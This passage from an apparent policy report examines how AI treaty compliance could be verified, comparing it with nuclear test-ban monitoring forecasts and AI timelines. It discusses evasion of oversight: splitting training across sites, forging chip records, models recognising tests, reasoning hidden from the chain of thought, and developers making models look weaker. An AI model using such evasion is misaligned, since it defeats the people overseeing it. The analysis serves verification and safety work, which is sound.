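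Governments could respond by lowering the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows for this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. If these limits stayed the same, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations to train could be trained without approval or monitoring after about four years at the threefold rate, or seven at the lower one.

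A lower limit also requires more sensitive monitoring. In the earlier example of compute accounting, inspectors could not explain 300,000 chip-hours in one month at a site with 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those hours amount to about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. A cheater who used that much unexplained compute every month would need 19 years to accumulate 10^26 operations, but less than nine months to accumulate 3.7 × 10^24. The same monitoring system could therefore be adequate when an agreement began and inadequate three years later, even if it remained just as accurate.

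### Limiting loss instead of compute

Another response is to limit a quantity that reflects gains in efficiency. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that always gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

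In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for developers setting safety standards and gave OpenAI's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures on December 4. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a series of common limits. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

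OpenAI's figures cover 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and 17 percent a year afterward.

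The cause of the acceleration matters for a compute limit, because inspectors who counted operations would have noticed if OpenAI had trained larger models but not if it had found better methods. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that both happened at once, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research to larger runs. The commenter considers this the leading explanation, but not a certain one. If it is right, part of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up. With less than a year of data after the break in the trend, it is too early to tell. Whatever the cause, negotiators who had planned a schedule of limits around the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have had to revise it within months.

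Loss is a better guide to capability than compute in one respect, because it falls when a developer uses better methods as well as when it uses more chips. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred loss for this reason. But loss is hard to compare between companies, because their software may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the first will have a 20 percent higher loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

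To verify compliance with a treaty, inspectors would have to measure loss on the right model, using text that its developer had not seen. A company under a limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive in AI testing.

### Capability gained after pretraining

A larger weakness of both loss and most compute thresholds is that developers can improve a model a great deal after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model tries many tasks and software adjusts it to favour whatever worked. Developers have used this to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and so use more compute at inference.

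OpenAI's figures show how much a rule based on pretraining could miss. Its GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all its progress in that time came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and identified reasoning models as the cause.

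A limit on training compute does not restrict how long a model can reason before it answers, and even long reasoning uses little compute compared with training. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, needs about two trillion operations to produce a token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 2 × 10^17 operations, one five-hundred-millionth of a training limit of 10^26 operations. That is still 100 times as much compute as it would use for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

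Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. Caputo was right that this assumption was fragile, but the paper also cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and OpenAI's loss figures have since fallen sharply. A government that stopped monitoring pretraining in 2025 would have missed that drop. The main source of progress at OpenAI seems to have changed twice in about four years, which is faster than most treaties are negotiated.

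A limit on one source of progress also encourages developers to use the others. Anthropic has pointed out that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

The verification tools have a similar gap. The proposal to slow the connections between groups of chips would hinder large training runs but is meant to leave inference unaffected. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model has to generate many trial answers to learn from. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover inference and later training. Inspectors would then have to know about every copy of a model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights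 inside a data centre and monitoring that site closely, but this would do little about models whose weights are already public.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also split a training run between data centres, so that no single site looks large enough to break a rule. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to train their best models in a few large data centres if nothing prevents it. But under a ban, a violator would probably spread the work out to avoid notice. Observations from before an agreement could therefore be a poor guide to what inspectors would face after it, much as seismologists learned little from ordinary nuclear tests about decoupled ones, which are set off in large underground cavities to muffle the shock.

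Falling compute requirements make this problem worse. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 chips would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. Ten such sites could do it in two months if the connections between them caused no delay. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a single site would need only about three weeks to reach the capability that originally required 10^26 operations. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

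Splitting a training run between sites makes it harder for inspectors to find a suspicious building, but gives them more chances to find other evidence of cheating. Each additional site means more staff who might talk and more equipment for intelligence agencies to find. The sites also have to exchange data, which inspectors could detect with network taps if they knew about the cables. Whether splitting the run helps a cheater overall depends on how little data the sites need to exchange, and developers have commercial reasons to reduce that amount.

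### Research that needs little compute

Because better methods make a compute limit less effective, an agreement could try to restrict the research that produces them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify.

Useful experiments can be so small that inspectors who monitor compute would be very unlikely to notice them. Patel and Han compared six years of progress in AI training using runs of at most 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty would begin to require approval. A single chip at the assumed speed could complete a run of that size in about seven hours. But Patel and Han were measuring known methods, and nobody can be sure that an improvement at this scale will hold for a frontier model. Developers usually need larger experiments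 to find out, and inspectors have some chance of noticing those.

Inspectors would therefore need evidence about people and their work. The draft treaty mentions interviews and whistleblowers. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen mechanisms in all, including search warrants, reviews of companies' training code, and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some of these are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable on closer study. How well they work would depend on what the agreement banned. Research that requires a large cluster leaves records and involves many people, while an idea that two people can test on a few chips may leave hardly any evidence.

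A code review or a search warrant would expose a company's most valuable secrets. Governments would also have to define banned research in a way that inspectors could apply, which is hard because a method that makes training cheaper is useful for ordinary products too. The nuclear test ban avoided this problem by banning explosions rather than research, but it allowed weapons laboratories to continue their calculations and simulations.

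### Why tests are weak evidence of what a model can't do

If inputs such as compute become a poor guide to what a model can do, inspectors could test the finished model directly. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Showing that it can't is much harder, because it may have failed only because the testers phrased the task badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early.

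Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who try 100 times have a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes. A user who tries 500 times is more than 99 percent likely to succeed at least once. Even with more attempts, testers would still have tested only one way of using the model. If someone later gave it better software or more time to reason, the old result would no longer apply.

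Public benchmarks also become outdated. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real software problems and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The tests also accept solutions they should reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions written by recent AI agents. A treaty that set its limit at a particular score on this benchmark would have been subject to these errors, and switching to another benchmark would have required a new limit.

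METR now has difficulty keeping its measurements current. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities useful for AI research and concluded that these abilities had also become harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had already warned, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, that developers were releasing models too quickly for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic evidence on how well they worked. By the time a careful study of an AI model is published, few people may still use that model, whereas seismologists could still learn from the Rainier test decades later.

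### Models that recognise tests

An AI model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 evaluations of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 evaluations of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap.

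This finding does not show that the models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Still, if a model behaves well in a test that it recognises, inspectors can't be confident that it will behave the same way elsewhere. More realistic tests would help, but testers would have to keep improving the tests as models got better at recognising them.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought, but this is useful only while the model does its important thinking there. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also learn to control what they write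 in their chain of thought. In a METR experiment from April 2026, a small amount of extra training raised the average rate at which four models followed instructions about their reasoning on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9 percent to 8.8 percent, which is still low.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by examining the calculations inside a model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic originally hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026 it said it was concentrating on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and translating a model's internal activity into text is more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

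That cautious assessment comes from people with full access to the models they study. A foreign inspector would need similar access to use the same tools, and a government might refuse it because a model's internal activity could reveal much about how its developer built it. Interpretability tools would also have to work on each new model, and success with one generation might not carry over to the next.

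### When AI finds flaws in cryptography

Many proposed tools rely on cryptography. A chip would sign its records so that nobody could alter them undetected, a network tap would store hashes of the data it saw, and inspectors would exchange encrypted messages with their equipment. These protections depend on mathematical problems that are widely believed to be too hard to solve.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their tests of unreleased models had separately exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Because the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies had reported them to the US government, which issued two notices on December 2. Three federal bodies said in one notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called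 the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in the other. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

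The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

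Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the discoveries affect any particular verification tool. If they affected the signatures a chip uses, someone who knew the method might forge a record of permitted work. The forged record would still pass every check, which would make it more dangerous than a sensor that visibly fails. Inspectors would also have no warning if a government made such a discovery and kept it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

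A forgery might still conflict with power readings or an employee's account. Engineers can also replace a weak algorithm if they designed the equipment to allow it. Replacement is much harder if the algorithm is built into the hardware of millions of chips, so it is safest to use the new standards from the start and assume they too may need replacing.

Developers are meanwhile becoming more dependent on cryptography. On November 2, a month before the announcement, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a company prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If a company had to prove a random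 one in a hundred of its answers, the proofs would take almost as much computation as producing all the answers. FlashProve is still far more practical than earlier systems, which needed weeks for a few pages of text. Trust in the proofs would depend on the mathematics behind them.

### Using AI to strengthen the checks

The same abilities can help inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses because they were testing what their models could do, and their warning gave defenders time to act. If AI researchers attacked verification tools in the same way before governments relied on them, they could find some of the flaws while they were still easy to fix.

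Automated testing has already made progress. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who discover such flaws. The company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The system attacks filters on a company's own products, not tools for verifying treaties, but designers of chip security or power sensors could use the same approach.

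AI can also help make the inspectors' software more trustworthy. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. It has traditionally taken so much expert labour that it was rarely used, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible on a much larger scale. A country might be more willing to accept monitoring software in its data centres if it could check a proof that the software reported only what the agreement allowed. The proof would not cover flaws in the chip running the software or mistakes in the specification.

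A more ambitious idea is to use an AI system as the inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could let an AI that they both trust examine secret models or data and report only whether they comply with the agreement. It could judge complicated questions that a power meter or a simple program cannot, without any foreign official seeing the secrets. The two countries would first have to agree that the AI inspector was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that the other side could not deceive it. To prove this, they would need the same evaluations and interpretability tools whose limits make an AI inspector attractive.

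Scher and Thiergart also propose designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models, given a few years of research and a lot of effort, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

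## Forecasts of when verification will work

Whether tools for verifying AI will be ready in time depends on how long they take to develop and how soon the AI systems that governments want to check arrive. Experts have published forecasts of both. Between 1958 and 1963, physicists and seismologists made similar forecasts about monitoring nuclear tests. We now know how most of those turned out, which gives some idea of how far to trust early forecasts about verification.

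### Scoring the nuclear forecasts

The table covers eleven claims from the test ban debates. Most of the later values come from Richards and Zavales, who compared what US officials heard at the time with what seismologists later learned. A claim counts as pessimistic if it made monitoring look harder than it turned out to be. Governments never built the networks proposed in 1958, so the later values for those networks are estimates based on others.

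| Claim | Date | Later value | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe Panel: 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile teams, could detect explosions down to 1 or 2 kilotons | April 1958 | Well under 1 kiloton, going by a network designed in 1994 | Pessimistic |
| Soviet delegation: existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests | Summer 1958 | Seismologists needed a new network and a new method | Optimistic |
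| Both sides: the direction of first motion would identify explosions | Summer 1958 | Noise made it unreliable | Optimistic |
| Latter and Brown: identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kiloton or more would take 650 stations | Summer 1958 | The International Monitoring System, with 170 planned seismic stations, detects about 0.5 kilotons | Pessimistic |
| Conference of Experts: about 170 posts would identify 90 percent of events of 5 kilotons or more | August 1958 | About magnitude 3, or less than 0.1 kilotons | Pessimistic |
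| US government: the same posts would achieve this only from about 20 kilotons | January 1959 | As above | More pessimistic |
| Romney: 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 | 1959 | About 7,500 | Pessimistic (2.7 times too many) |
| Romney: a dense worldwide network would detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5 | 1959 | 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations | Pessimistic (signals ten times too large) |
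| Romney: each year, 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions | 1959 | About zero | Pessimistic |
| US estimate: 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4.75, and 600 exceed 4.0 | Before mid-1962 | About 40 and 170 | Pessimistic (2.5 and 3.5 times too many) |
| Romney: monitors could detect most tests in granite down to 1 kiloton | March 1963 | By the late 1960s, routine identification from about 1.2 kilotons at the main Soviet test site | Roughly right |

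Eight of the eleven claims were too pessimistic. Latter's claim that a cavity could shrink a test's signal by a factor of 300 was also too pessimistic. The table probably overstates the pattern, because some of the claims depend on each other and a history of how advisers underestimated monitoring will include many underestimates. The Bethe Panel also ignored deliberate evasion, so its figure was pessimistic only about tests that nobody was trying to hide.

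The Geneva network's forecast threshold rose from 5 to 20 kilotons in less than five months, which made the forecast less accurate. The new evidence correctly showed that noise often hid the first motion. But the US government treated this weakness in one method as a limit on the whole network, although the same stations could also have recorded surface waves.

### Why the experts were wrong

The experts had useful signals from only one underground explosion in early 1958, and from three by the end of the year. Seismologists used the October 1958 tests to lower their estimate of the Rainier test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, but each figure had an uncertainty of 0.4, more than twice the size of the correction. The chief US negotiator nevertheless told his Soviet counterpart that earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given yield might be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts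 in Geneva had thought.

They also extrapolated from atypical places and periods. Americans judged Soviet tests as if they took place in Nevada's rock. They based their counts of shallow Soviet earthquakes on records from 1932 and 1936, and newer data reduced the number above magnitude 4 by more than two-thirds.

Errors like these multiply when a forecast combines several estimates, as Romney's did. By the relation between magnitude and yield that Romney apparently used, a 5-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.4. If 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and the number falls tenfold with each further unit, about 8,600 are at least as large as the explosion. By the later figures, 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 and a 5-kiloton test in East Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 5.0, so only about 800 earthquakes are at least as large. Together, the two corrections remove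 over 90 percent of the possible false alarms before anyone tries to identify them. In Romney's forecast, a 5-kiloton explosion was also close to the limit of detection. By the later figures, its signal would be at least 30 times larger than the weakest one a network could reliably detect, so analysts would have clear records to study.

The most important mistake was assuming that first motion would remain the main way to identify explosions. Until 1963, experts discussed almost nothing but P-waves. Specialists in quarry blasting had known for years that explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves, so the surface-wave method was not a complete surprise. American delegates in Geneva had listed several methods that might work after more research, but a cautious adviser could hardly promise a president that one of them would succeed. Advisers who count only proven methods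 tend to underestimate how much a field will improve when it is about to receive a lot of money.

Some errors were about cost rather than seismology. In May 1960 a study sponsored by the US Defense Department put the cost of 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union at $1 billion to $5 billion, which horrified the US secretary of state. The plan turned out to include large American airfields on Soviet territory and icebreakers to bring in supplies. Within weeks the government declared the study invalid.

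By 1963 the forecasts had improved. Romney's estimate for granite was close to what monitors could do a few years later, and by then seismologists had data from several countries and kinds of rock.

In these claims, the experts mostly predicted what a network could do once someone built it, and hardly ever how long the research would take. One of the few schedules on record, for Project Dribble, the US study of decoupling, allowed a year for a cavity that workers had not begun more than two years later. The record is therefore a good guide to how experts misjudge a tool's performance, but not to how they misjudge when it will be ready.

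### How long the AI tools might take

The most detailed estimates of how long AI verification mechanisms will take to develop come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024). They reviewed the literature and talked to specialists, then rated the feasibility of most of the mechanisms they considered and gave a range of years for developing them. The table shows some of these estimates, with the dates they would imply if serious work began in January 2027.

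| Tool | Feasibility | Time to design and put in place | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | During 2027 |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | High | 1–3 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Early 2028 to early 2032 |
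| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years | Early 2028 to early 2033 |
| A secure processor sealed in beside each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Early 2029 to early 2032 |
| Better evaluations of AI models | Medium | 1–5 years | Early 2028 to early 2032 |
| Software that stops chips from training models | Low | 2–15 years | Early 2029 to early 2042, if ever |

A high rating means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. A medium rating means the tool needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. A low rating means the tool is very difficult, either politically or technically. All the estimates assume that governments worldwide respond to AI as urgently as the United States did to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that thousands of people are available to put the tools in place. Scher and Thiergart call these "very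 optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of the figures, which they describe as quick and preliminary.

Governments have made no such effort in the two years since publication, so the estimates remain untested. Engineers have built parts of some tools in that time. For example, they have tested power sensors on single chips and started a pilot of recomputation on one rack. This is encouraging, but still far from equipping a rival's data centres.

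The forecast also depends on whether an agreement needs all of the tools or just one. Suppose three tools each have an independent 50 percent chance of being ready within three years. There is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will be ready by then, but only a 12.5 percent chance that all three will be. Baker and colleagues hope for several layers that could each verify compliance alone, which would make the higher figure more relevant. But some of the tools depend on others. Recomputation, for example, needs a trusted place to repeat the work and some assurance that the records are complete.

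Chip manufacturing sets a firmer limit. In a 2026 Center for Humane Technology interview, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said that manufacturers must fix a chip's design about a year before production starts. They then need at least another year to make enough of the new chips to account for most of the world's AI compute. Even with a finished design today, reaching that share would take at least two years. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said in the same interview that equipment able to resist tampering by a state was "well over a year away".

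Fist thought that governments could nevertheless build a basic system within 12 months, using features in existing chips and human inspections. Fist estimated that it would take about 10,000 inspections a year to be 90 percent confident that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are where their owners say they are. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 inspections a year at nuclear sites. But Fist also called the existing chip features "extremely brittle" against tampering, and knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

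### How soon the systems might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

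One group used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and one version of the group's own detailed model gives February 2027. Several of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

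The largest single influence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that its models' combined test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research now accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in speed. Lifland and colleagues derived from this that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since

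1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR also tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, which gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the lower end, the same formula gives 1.08, which would mean AI had hardly accelerated its own development. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the published report omits the detailed evidence.

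The group's forecasts have changed direction before. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their most aggressive forecast at that point gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is.

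Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect rapid progress, but their forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by some time in 2029. On November 25, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both have unusually good information about unreleased systems, but they also lead a company that benefits from high expectations.

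On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks. He plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Most of the technical tools would not be ready in time for either effort, even on Scher and Thiergart's optimistic assumptions. Both could still start with written reports, outside evaluators and a register of chips, but these would provide weak evidence if a government were determined to cheat.

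### The pessimistic argument

Taken together, the two sets of forecasts suggest an argument that verification will come too late. It has four premises:

- Seismologists took about a decade to monitor nuclear tests as well as governments had wanted.
- AI verification is now at a similarly early stage.
- The AI systems that worry governments most may arrive within two or three years.
- Nobody can compress the remaining work enough to finish it by then.

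If all of these premises are true, there is a serious chance that governments will lack reliable verification when they most need it. The premises can be tested against the evidence so far, except for the one about how far money, people and AI itself could shorten the work, which is a separate question.

### Did test monitoring really take a decade?

Richards and Zavales judge that seismic monitoring met the US standard of 1963 in the late 1960s, about a decade after the Geneva talks of 1958. But the central discovery came much sooner. The United States began Project Vela in 1959, and Brune and colleagues published their comparison of surface waves in June 1963. Seismologists spent much of the remaining time setting up stations, checking the method in new regions and waiting for more nuclear tests. On this precedent, a workable method might take about four or five years to appear, rather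 than ten.

Pessimists can reply that ten years is too short. By the late 1960s, seismologists had a way for one country to monitor another from outside, but a system shared by many governments took much longer. The Group of Scientific Experts started work on a shared system in 1976, and by 2006 governments had completed little more than half of the International Monitoring System. An AI agreement between rivals would probably require shared equipment inside data centres, which is closer to the shared system than to monitoring from outside.

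However, the shared system was slow largely for political reasons. For most of those years governments had no comprehensive treaty in sight, so they had little reason to hurry. The premise is a reasonable description of how long the work took, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the work could have been done.

### Is AI verification at the same stage?

By some measures, seismology and AI verification looked alike at the start. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, and Fist believed in 2026 that fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering of AI verification. In both fields, the leading methods had done well only on small or unusual samples.

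AI verification may even be further behind in one respect, because governments have not decided what an AI agreement would limit, whereas seismologists knew they had to detect explosions. Amodo, the engineering firm running the recomputation pilot, says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims are most important to verify. Some tools work for several kinds of rule, but others would be useful for only one. Engineers could spend two years on a sensor that distinguishes training from inference, then find that negotiators want to limit something else.

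AI verification can borrow from mature fields such as cryptography, chip security and the inspection of industrial sites. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, and NVIDIA has built a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a distant server. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Seismologists studying how to detect nuclear tests in 1958 could draw on earthquake science, but they had much less ready-made equipment.

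These advantages mostly help when the owner cooperates, since Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could still get around the technical layers.

The comparison also depends on the decade's starting date. Amodo traces the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. A decade from then would end in 2030, but if the count starts with serious government funding, the decade has hardly begun.

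AI verification today is perhaps best compared to nuclear test detection in either 1958 or 1963. If recomputation and power sensors survive determined attacks in full-sized data centres, researchers already have the equivalent of the surface-wave method, and most of the remaining work is engineering. If these tools fail, as first motion did, the field still lacks its main method. People in 1958 could not tell which situation they were in, because first motion also seemed plausible until researchers tried it on enough explosions. Only large, hostile tests of the AI tools can show which situation the field is in now.

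### Will the systems arrive within two or three years?

One objection is that AI forecasts are too unstable to plan around. The AI Futures Project drastically revised its view within three months, partly because of a guess about how much AI was contributing to research. The US government also revised its forecast for the Geneva network within months, and made it worse. The November forecasts could be a similar mistake.

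But the premise is only that the systems may arrive soon. A government can take that possibility seriously without thinking it likely, just as it can maintain an army without expecting a war. Forecasts can also err in the other direction, and the AI Futures Project now thinks its August forecast was too slow. Rejecting the premise would require good evidence that such systems are unlikely before 2030, and unstable forecasts don't provide it.

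Tools that arrive late could still be useful. Governments might want to check each other's AI work long after the first superhuman AI researcher appeared, just as they adopted a nuclear test ban in 1996, after more than 2,000 tests. But if these systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, the country that has them might gain a large lead while others wait for inspectors. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Late tools could limit how widely such systems spread but could not prevent the first from being built.

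The strongest objection is that an agreement could itself delay the AI systems. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development, but a treaty would do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to full limits. The agreement would also restrict research that might undermine verification, so inspectors would not have to keep up with every new technique. The paper suggests that these restrictions are more feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research.

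*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on AI research. It gives decentralised training, which spreads a training run over many sites, as an example of research that governments might ban to protect verification. If the ban worked, hidden training would stay concentrated enough that inspectors might find it. Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests had no comparable option, because a treaty could not change how rock weakens seismic signals.

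This objection may seem circular, since governments want verification before they agree to slow down. They could partly avoid this problem by starting with crude methods. Inspectors can, without advanced tools, count chips or confirm that some are switched off, and Fist's 12-month system could support a modest first agreement. Governments could then use the time gained to develop something better. In the meantime, they would have to accept heavy burdens or considerable doubt, which the United States and the Soviet Union would not do for underground nuclear tests in 1963.

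The time gained might also run out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a country that leads in AI and one that follows. Each country will keep to the pause as long as its gains from cooperation at least cover the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. But if the world keeps adding compute during the pause, a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. For example, if a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months, and the speed of such projects doubles each year, one started a year later would take six months and one started after two years would take three. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, so it would need better monitoring to stay equally safe.

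In Gan's example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If a pause started in January 2027, the 18.9 months would end in July 2028, about five months before new verifiable chips could make up most of the world's compute on Fist's schedule. With matching safety research, cooperation would last just long enough for the chips to reach that share. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they show why a pause without progress on monitoring could fail. Limiting chip production as well would make cooperation last longer, because a cheater would have less new compute to use.

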